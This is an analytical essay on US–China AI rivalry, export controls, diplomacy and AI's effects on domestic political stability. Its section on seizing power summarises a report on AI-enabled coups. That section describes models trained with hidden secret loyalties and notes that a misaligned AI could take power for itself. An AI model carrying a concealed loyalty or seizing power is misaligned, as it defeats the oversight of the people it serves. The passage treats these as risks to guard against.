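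The sequence also differs from Richardson's model, in which strong reactions never stop. Here each side learned that the other could shut down its factories, and both pulled back. The technology analyst Paul Triolo, another of DigiChina's contributors, argues that both sides had overdone such threats and that escalating to force a settlement had become "a dead end". The truce now runs until January 10, 2027, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

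### Did the controls slow China or spur it on?

Chinese developers provide good evidence that the controls hurt them. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who had little reason to make American policy look effective, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. In November 2026 The Business Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost all its rented Nvidia chips (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*).

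That would have a smaller effect on China's lag than it seems. If a company releases a major model every six months, its newest model is three months old on average. If it releases one every year, the average is six months. So if each new model were as close to the frontier as before, Moonshot's average lag would grow by about three months. The lag would grow more if Moonshot also had to train smaller models.

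The evidence for substitution is about chips. Fudan University says that Chinese companies supplied more than 41% of the AI chips shipped in China in 2025, that DeepSeek's V4 runs on several Chinese chips, including Huawei's, and that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC is expanding its advanced production. It also cites a report that China's share of Nvidia's revenue had fallen from more than 20% to about 5%. Huang used to argue that controls would cause this, although Nvidia also lost billions of dollars in sales because of the controls.

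Chinese companies' market share can rise, however, without their selling any more chips. Suppose they sell 40 chips and foreign companies sell 60. If controls cut foreign sales to 20, the Chinese share rises from 40% to 67%. Beijing also wanted its own chip industry long before 2022 and set up a national investment fund for chips in 2014, so some of the substitution would have happened anyway. But the controls probably did change the behaviour of private companies, which had little reason to buy inferior Chinese chips while they could get Nvidia's.

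Bessent thinks Chinese chips are "probably many years behind". If he is right, the controls have so far deprived Chinese developers of more compute than domestic chips have replaced. But the controls have not kept Chinese models more than several months behind, because better methods, rented chips and copying have made up much of the difference.

Both effects can be real, since a shortage of chips hurts immediately while a domestic industry takes a decade to build. Controls therefore make much more sense to people who expect the next few years to settle who dominates AI than to people who expect a long contest between two economies. In a long contest, China might have an industry by the 2030s that the United States could no longer threaten.

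### The model withdrawal of June 2026

Export controls can also apply to finished models. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used these controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, 2026). The models returned on July 1. OpenAI also initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

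These steps went further than the White House's announced policy. An executive order that same month called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's analysis calls the result a licensing system in practice. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information, so foreign customers can't predict what would trigger another withdrawal.

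Export rules can also affect users in the United States. American law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner there as an export, so a company that can't check each user's nationality may have to block everyone's access.

The remote-access rule has since removed the AI Diffusion Rule's legal category for model weights. That is unlikely to reassure foreign governments much, because the US government evidently didn't need the Diffusion Rule to stop access to a model. BIS had stopped enforcing that rule a year before it acted against Anthropic.

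Companies can limit access to their models without a government order. In spring 2026 Anthropic kept its model Mythos from general release so that hackers couldn't exploit it, AFP reported. Lee writes that this caused fear in Beijing, where officials realised that Americans might use Mythos to find security flaws in Chinese telecoms and logistics networks, while Chinese defenders couldn't use it. American allies don't expect Washington to attack them, but their banks and power grids have similar flaws, and a criminal may eventually get a similar model. Britain has been better placed than most. Its AI Security Institute has compared a Chinese model with Mythos 5, which suggests that it could test the American one, though protecting a whole country's networks would take far more access than testing does.

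### The choices of middle powers

Middle powers are states that have significant economic or diplomatic influence but do not build the leading AI models. They have four broad options, and most of these states combine several.

| Choice | Example | What the state gains | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Align with Washington | United Arab Emirates | The best chips and models | Washington can stop or delay them |
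| Use Chinese open-weight models | Singapore's SEA-LION language models | Cheap models that nobody can switch off | Months behind the frontier, and later versions may not be open |
| Build domestic models | South Korea | Control over the model and its language skills | High cost, and still needs foreign chips |
| Form a coalition | Canada and other democracies | Shared costs and more bargaining power | Slow, and members want different things |

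The Emirates have gone furthest in aligning with the United States. In May 2025 they announced a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts and OpenAI among its users. The Emirati company G42 had already begun to phase out Chinese hardware to reassure Washington. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and the Saudi company Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. At about two kilowatts per chip, including cooling, 35,000 chips need roughly 70 megawatts, or 1.4% of the campus's planned capacity. Washington can therefore approve the rest in instalments and ask for something in return each time.

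The Emirates have leverage too, since they offer money and electricity that American companies want. But they depend more on the arrangement than the companies do, because a data centre without chips is worth very little and the companies can build elsewhere.

Countries aligned with the United States are not guaranteed access to its advanced chips. In December 2025 the US State Department launched Pax Silica, a group to secure the AI supply chain from minerals to finished chips. Singapore was among the first to join, with Japan, South Korea and Britain, and the Emirates, Qatar and India followed in early 2026. Less than a year after Singapore joined, the remote-access rule put it on a list of countries that need licences for advanced chips, along with Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. Morrison Foerster note that the rule exempts most sales to American companies operating in those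 countries. The easiest way for these countries to get the best chips may now be to host an American cloud company, which gives Washington more control over what happens to the chips.

Washington may also demand more from its partners. Fudan University mentions a bill, the MATCH Act, that aims to align allies' controls on chipmaking machines with American ones. ABC News reports that some proposals would compel the Netherlands and Japan to match the American controls. ASML gives the Netherlands more bargaining power than almost any other middle power has, but since 2019 American pressure has shaped whom the company may sell to.

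Singapore has hedged between the US and China by using models from both. In late 2025 its national AI programme built a new version of SEA-LION, a family of models for Southeast Asian languages, on Alibaba's Qwen, after using American open-weight models for earlier versions. Malaysia tried to hedge with hardware in May 2025, when a deputy minister announced a national AI system running on Huawei chips, but her office withdrew the statement within about a day. Downloading a Chinese model attracts much less attention than installing Chinese chips, and Washington has fewer ways to punish it.

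Domestic models only partly reduce the dependence. South Korea's government is paying local companies to build them, but Nvidia agreed in October 2025 to supply the country with more than 260,000 chips. Even France's Mistral has trailed the frontier by more than a year, and a country with less money would probably be further behind.

Coalitions remain mostly an aspiration, and none has yet built a frontier model. Canadian prime minister Mark Carney told the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that middle powers should act together. He said Canada was working with other democracies on AI so that it would not have to choose between dominant states and giant cloud companies.

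In the June withdrawal, a foreign company that relied on Anthropic's best models would have lost them for 19 days, or about 5% of the year. If it had downloaded an open-weight model as a backup, it could have kept working with a model a few months behind. For ordinary office work, using both is probably better than relying on either alone. A backup works less well in cyber defence, where open-weight models are weakest, and it wouldn't help much if Washington cut off a country for years.

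### US–China talks from 2024 to 2026

The first official US–China talks on AI took place in Geneva on May 14, 2024. That November, presidents Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The commitment required little of either government, since neither was known to be planning to let a machine decide, and they set up no way to verify it. But both governments published it, so each can cite it if the other wavers. The planned second round of talks did not happen after Trump returned to office in 2025.

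The US and Chinese governments described the results of the May 2026 Beijing summit differently. China's foreign ministry announced that the presidents had agreed to launch a government dialogue on AI. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) did not mention AI, although Bessent had told CNBC that "the two AI superpowers are going to start talking". According to Fudan University, Trump first said that chip controls "didn't come up" and then said that they did.

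By September the two governments had agreed on specific steps. Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in New York and kept chip controls out of those talks (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Days later, during Xi's visit to Washington, the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, CBS News reported.

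Neither side has explained when it would use the incident channel. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) added that public statements did not identify who would staff the channel. These details matter because, if an American company's agents accidentally broke into a Chinese network, a warning within an hour might prevent retaliation, while one sent after a week of legal review would not.

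Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, the day the remote-access rule took effect. The table compares the two governments' accounts of their three meetings in 2026.

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | Nothing on AI in the fact sheet. Bessent spoke of a protocol to keep powerful models from criminals and terrorists | The presidents agreed to launch an AI dialogue |
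| Washington, September | A "Super Intelligence" dialogue and incident channel, and an agreement to use that name | The same dialogue and channel, but under the name "artificial intelligence" |
| Shenzhen, November | The presidents agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI | Xi called for coordination on safety risks and for AI to remain under human control |

The September difference looks like one of vocabulary, since Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) kept the old term. The November difference is more serious. Bessent called the military agreement one of the main achievements of Trump's trip, but Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) did not mention military AI. Xi's remark about human control could cover weapons, but he was urging it, not reporting an agreement. Until Beijing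 confirms Bessent's account, the military agreement is weaker than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons.

Even on Bessent's account, it is hard to tell what the agreement forbids. He said first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that neither side should launch a major military operation without a human. The second version would let an army have a general approve an invasion and then leave thousands of drones to choose their own targets, which the first would forbid.

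Before the trip, Bessent had also said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Neither his later account nor Xinhua's mentions such an exchange or says that the dialogue's November round took place. Some analysts said Trump had gained little from the three summits, according to AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026).

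### Rules for autonomous weapons

Two days after the Shenzhen meeting, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons, a subject they had discussed for 13 years. Experts now have two years to draft a text, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), but governments did not decide whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

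The Geneva talks work by consensus, so the United States, China and Russia could each have blocked the decision. Their consent therefore matters, but each can still block the final text. The text could also define the weapons so narrowly that it restricts almost nothing. In 2018 China proposed restricting only weapons that meet several conditions, including that nobody can stop them once they start and that they learn to exceed what their makers intended. Hardly any army wants such a weapon, so a ban based on this definition would cover almost no real drones.

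Meanwhile, armed forces are still building their capacity for autonomous warfare. DefenseScoop reported that an internal Pentagon memo of November 30 set October 1, 2027 as the date for a new Autonomous Warfare Command to begin work.

### Does race framing prevent agreement?

Describing AI as a race does not always prevent agreement. American leaders did so throughout 2026 and still agreed to a dialogue and an incident channel with China. In 2024, Biden's officials negotiated the statement on nuclear weapons while restricting China's access to chips and privately speaking of keeping China from winning.

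Race framing also doesn't easily explain why talks stopped in 2025 and resumed in 2026, since the Trump administration used it in both years. By 2026, the rare-earth truce had made both governments more careful, and several of DigiChina's contributors think the release of Mythos had made the dangers of AI seem real in both capitals. Fudan University quotes Bessent as saying that the United States could discuss AI with China because "we are in the lead". This slightly supports Aschenbrenner's view that a country in the lead is in a position to negotiate, though Bessent had an obvious political reason to describe the talks as a sign of strength.

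Race framing seems to have more effect on what the two sides agree to. In September Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, The Straits Times reported. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, welcomed dialogue but warned that it must not "drift toward global governance", according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen Trump again opposed global rules while Xi called for coordination. Xi may be sincere, but a country that is behind also gains more from rules that slow the leader.

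The agreements fit this pattern. Sending an alert about an accident or keeping a human in charge of nuclear weapons does not slow either side's AI development. Bessent made this distinction when he said the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition". Chip controls, which do affect the speed of development, were not part of the September talks and became stricter in November. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts see the controls as a threat to the improvement in relations.

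But rivals often agree first on measures that demand little of them, whether or not they describe themselves as racing. A limit on training would also be hard to verify, and neither government trusts the other to keep secret promises. Separating these causes would require a proposal that slowed both sides and that both could verify. If leaders rejected it because they wanted to win, critics of race framing would have a strong case. Neither government's account of the 2026 meetings includes such a proposal.

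## Political stability inside states

AI could change how leaders stay in power at home. Governments might come to depend on money from AI companies instead of their citizens' work, and they might find it easier to watch and suppress opponents. Both changes would mostly strengthen rulers. Many citizens might also lose their jobs, which would mostly threaten their rulers' hold on power.

### Rulers who don't need taxpayers

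A rentier state lives mainly on income from a resource, usually oil, instead of on taxes. Smith and Waldner's *Rethinking the Resource Curse* traces the idea to Hossein Mahdavy's 1970 essay on Iran. Mahdavy argued that a government with enough oil money can spend without taxing its citizens, so it can ignore them, bribe pressure groups and coerce dissidents. Later writers shortened his argument to "no representation without taxation".

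The first large statistical test, Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), covered 113 states from 1971 to 1997 and found that oil exporters were less democratic than similar countries, and not only in the Middle East. But Haber and Menaldo's *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) used data going back to 1800 to compare countries with their own past, and found no evidence that oil wealth held back democracy.

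*The Big Oil Change* (Andersen and Ross, 2014) reanalysed the same data and concluded that each side was right about a different period. Between 1940 and 1980, oil producers became democracies at almost exactly the same rate as other countries. After 1980, other countries became democracies at more than twice the producers' rate, or five times if only countries with at least $500 of oil and gas per person count as producers.

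Andersen and Ross attribute the change to a shift in who received the oil money. Until the late 1960s, a handful of Western companies kept most of the profits from poorer countries' oil. In the 1970s, governments nationalised the industry or forced better contracts on the companies, and the income began to flow to rulers.

The finding is still disputed. Smith and Waldner argue that the problem is largely confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula, while Latin American oil producers became democratic. They suspect that oil helped some tiny Gulf monarchies survive as separate states, which would leave too many oil-rich autocracies in any sample. *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, by O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, found no robust long-run effect of oil on three measures of democracy and freedom. The evidence is probably strong enough to show that oil money has helped some autocracies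 last since about 1980, but not that it usually destroys democracies.

In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that AI income could have the same effect. If AI does most of the work, a government will collect most of its revenue from AI companies, and schools and hospitals will no longer pay for themselves through a more productive workforce. They expect a stronger effect than oil's, because AI doesn't run out and could also replace officials and soldiers. Their warning sign is a government budget that looks less like the average OECD country's, where company taxes bring in only a small share of revenue, and more like Saudi Arabia's, where oil brings in 75%.

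The United States is a long way from that point. In fiscal year 2024, the federal government got about 84% of its revenue from personal income and payroll taxes. If it had taxed all of Nvidia's profit for the year to January 2025 at the full 21% rate, it would have collected about $15 billion, or 0.3% of its revenue.

AI also differs from oil in that private companies own it and keep most of the profits. Western oil companies did the same before the 1970s, and in that period oil had no clear effect on democracy. Competition from open-weight models can shrink AI companies' profits. These companies also need customers with money to spend, whereas an oil state can sell all its oil abroad. Drago and Laine reply that much of the economy could eventually run without human consumers, but that would require far more capable AI than today's.

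Existing institutions matter too. Norway was a stable democracy with an honest bureaucracy before it found oil, and it put the money in a fund now worth more than $300,000 per citizen. American voters could likewise demand a share of AI profits even if they paid little tax. China is more like the countries where oil seems to matter, because its government doesn't face competitive elections and could take over its AI companies more easily than the American government could.

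Autocracies with similar incomes can differ widely in how well their people live. Oman cut child deaths from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, which had similar resource income per person, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Oman's record casts doubt on a claim in *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes taxing AI's output, that most people in countries such as Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. According to research that Drago and Laine cite, Gulf rulers built welfare states partly because they feared revolt. They doubt that fear of revolt would protect people from a government with advanced AI, which could spot rebels early and use drones against them.

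### Job loss, voting and unrest

New machines have caused riots before. In the early 1830s, English farm workers smashed threshing machines, which had taken away much of their winter work. The economists Bruno Caprettini and Joachim Voth used newspaper advertisements to identify which parishes had the machines, and found that riots were roughly twice as common in those parishes. The machines caused less rioting where workers could find other jobs nearby.

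In modern democracies, the best evidence comes from votes. Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig found that British regions more exposed to Chinese imports voted more heavily to leave the European Union in 2016. An increase in exposure of one standard deviation (a typical difference between regions) added about two percentage points to the Leave vote.

Two studies of the 2016 US presidential election reached almost the same conclusion but identified different causes. David Autor and his co-authors estimated that Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and therefore the presidency, if Chinese imports had grown half as fast. Carl Frey and his co-authors estimated that she would have won the same states if the use of industrial robots had stopped growing in the years before the vote. Both estimates can be right, because Donald Trump won those states by fewer than 80,000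 votes in total and even a small effect could have changed the result.

These studies show that job losses can change who governs, which isn't the same as making a state unstable. They also concern factory towns, where many people lost the same kind of work at once. AI threatens office workers, who are spread across many places and may find it harder to organise or easier to find new jobs.

Evidence that AI itself was destroying jobs was mixed in 2025. Stanford economists found in American payroll records that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed ones. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found that chatbots had almost no effect on pay or working hours. Both studies largely predate AI agents that can work alone for hours, so neither is a reliable guide to late 2026.

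Public unease about AI is easier to document than unrest. The October 2026 poll found that most American adults think AI is developing too fast, but people can hold that view without fearing for their jobs or taking part in unrest. In the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) warns that job losses could escalate into a violent backlash like those during some earlier technological revolutions. The warning describes a possibility based on history, not a forecast based on current data.

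Countries that lead in AI may have more money to compensate people who lose their jobs, but they may not spend it that way. Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson studied American areas that faced more competition from Chinese imports between 1990 and 2007. For each extra $1,000 of imports per worker, yearly wage income fell by about $549 per working-age adult, while government benefits rose by only about $58 per person. The United States was the world's richest large economy at the time, so it could have afforded to spend more.

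Countries that sell office work abroad have fewer options. The Philippines earned about $38 billion in 2024 from call centres and similar services, which employed about 1.8 million people. If AI replaced a quarter of that business, the country would lose export income worth about 2% of its GDP and perhaps 450,000 jobs. Its government would also collect less tax while more people needed help.

Budget cuts could then add to the anger. Jacopo Ponticelli and Voth found that cuts in European countries between 1919 and 2008 tended to coincide with more riots, demonstrations and strikes. Nobody knows whether the same would happen in the Philippines or India. Their service industries could instead grow if AI made each worker more productive.

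### Surveillance and unrest in China

Rulers can also use AI to prevent protests. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) tested whether Chinese authorities buy facial recognition in response to unrest, and whether it works. The paper combined news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with data on almost three million government purchasing contracts.

Local police in China bought more facial recognition after unrest. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Unrest and purchases might have had a common cause, such as a local economic crisis, so the researchers also estimated the effect using only unrest that they could predict from the weather and from protests elsewhere in China on the same day. This estimate was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

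Beraja and colleagues tested whether the technology worked by comparing areas when the weather and events elsewhere made unrest more likely. The table shows how much unrest rose when these conditions worsened by one standard deviation.

| Technology the local government had bought | Rise in unrest with an average amount | Rise with one standard deviation more |
|---|---|---|
| Police facial recognition | 0.92 | 0.69 |
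| Police facial recognition combined with high-resolution cameras | 0.91 | 0.34 |
| Facial recognition for other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools | 0.94 | 0.89 |

More police facial recognition cut the effect of these conditions by about a quarter, and by well over half when combined with cameras. The difference in the last row is small enough to be due to chance, which helps rule out the explanation that well-run local governments both buy new technology and have fewer protests.

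The result is still less certain than the table suggests. Police choose where to install the technology, so areas with a lot of it may differ in ways the researchers couldn't measure. In the simplest analysis, the effect of facial recognition without cameras has only borderline statistical significance. The data also include only unrest that journalists reported, so an area would look calmer if the authorities there got better at hiding protests. Beraja and colleagues argue, however, that Chinese censors have generally not targeted reports of local unrest.

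They also caution that China does not owe its stability mainly to AI. In November 2022, people in many Chinese cities protested against pandemic restrictions despite surveillance cameras, and the government dropped most of the restrictions within weeks. Surveillance may have helped the police find protesters afterwards, but it didn't stop them from gathering or the government from giving in.

### Exports of surveillance technology

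China also sells this technology to other governments. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,636 international deals between 2008 and 2021. China was the largest exporter with 250 deals, and the United States was close behind with 215. China's surveillance exports were skewed towards autocracies and weak democracies compared with its exports of other advanced technologies, while American exports showed no such bias.

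Autocracies and weak democracies were also more likely to buy from China in years of unrest. A one-standard-deviation increase in unrest raised the chance of a deal that year by about 7 to 10 percentage points. The researchers found no such pattern for purchases from the United States or for mature democracies.

It is much less clear that the purchases keep autocrats in power. Of the 21 countries that bought more than the median amount of Chinese surveillance AI during unrest, one became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 that bought less. With so few countries, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large almost one time in five. Elections also became less fair in autocracies that bought American surveillance AI during unrest, although that estimate is less precise. A ruler who wants more control may simply buy surveillance technology and rig elections at the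 same time, whoever the supplier is.

### Seizing power with fewer supporters

Even a ruler with perfect surveillance needs people to carry out orders. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, many of the soldiers sent to parliament acted half-heartedly, and legislators got inside and voted to end it within hours. *AI-enabled coups* (2025), by the research group Forethought, argues that AI could replace the soldiers, officials and engineers whose refusal can stop a coup.

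The report describes three ways this could happen. A head of government could replace staff with AI systems that obey only one person. Someone at an AI company could train a model to have a secret loyalty, which would stay hidden after the army or government adopted the model. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to plan a coup, hack their opponents or design weapons.

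Forethought proposes that developers and governments forbid AI from helping with coups and build that rule into the models. It also recommends that outside experts check models for secret loyalties and that companies tell the public what their systems can do. Under its proposals, several independent groups would have access to the best AI, so that no leader or company could use it without others being able to respond.

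The argument that AI could enable a coup depends on AI that doesn't yet exist and on institutions that give it real power. Armies still consist mostly of people. Several American companies also have models near the frontier, so opponents of a coup would have capable AI too. Those protections would weaken if one company pulled far ahead or if armies came to rely on robots. An online commenter on *AI-enabled coups* added that a plotter would have too few people to check the AI and would have to trust it, which could let a misaligned AI take power for itself.

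A race could make these checks harder to keep, since a government in a hurry may treat them as delays. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon also shows that what one side considers a safeguard can look like a threat to the other. A company that can restrict its models may stop a government from misusing them, but the same control could let the company build in a secret loyalty. Requiring a human to approve major military operations wouldn't solve the problem either, because that person could be leading a coup. The **protection** would depend on how many people had to agree.

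### Trouble at home and competition abroad

Leaders in trouble at home sometimes start conflicts abroad to rally support. Argentina's military government invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982 during an economic crisis and growing protests. But Giacomo Chiozza and Hein Goemans found that leaders who were more likely to lose office were less likely to start international crises.

China's record also gives some reason to expect restraint. Taylor Fravel counted 23 territorial disputes since 1949 and found that China offered substantial compromises in 17, usually when its leaders faced threats at home, such as the 1959 revolt in Tibet. But giving up remote land in return for a neighbour's help against rebels is very different from slowing down AI development, and none of this research covers competition over technology.

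Unrest can strengthen a country's AI industry even if its leaders don't want more competition. In the Chinese data, a company that won its first police contract after local unrest produced about 10 more software products over the next two years, an increase of 49%, and became three times as likely to start exporting. Beraja and colleagues think access to police data helped. But these companies made facial recognition software, and that experience may be of little use for building frontier language models.

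Disruption could also slow down the country leading in AI. Jackson argues that a country that adopts advanced AI later but copes better with accidents and job losses could overtake the one that developed it first. On that view, spending on displaced workers may help a country compete.

American job losses from imports are probably the closest example of job losses leading to confrontation abroad. Anger in factory towns helped elect a president who then imposed tariffs on China. But those voters blamed a foreign country, whereas Americans who lose their jobs to AI will mostly lose them to American companies. They may demand limits on those companies instead, unless politicians persuade them that slowing down would let China win.
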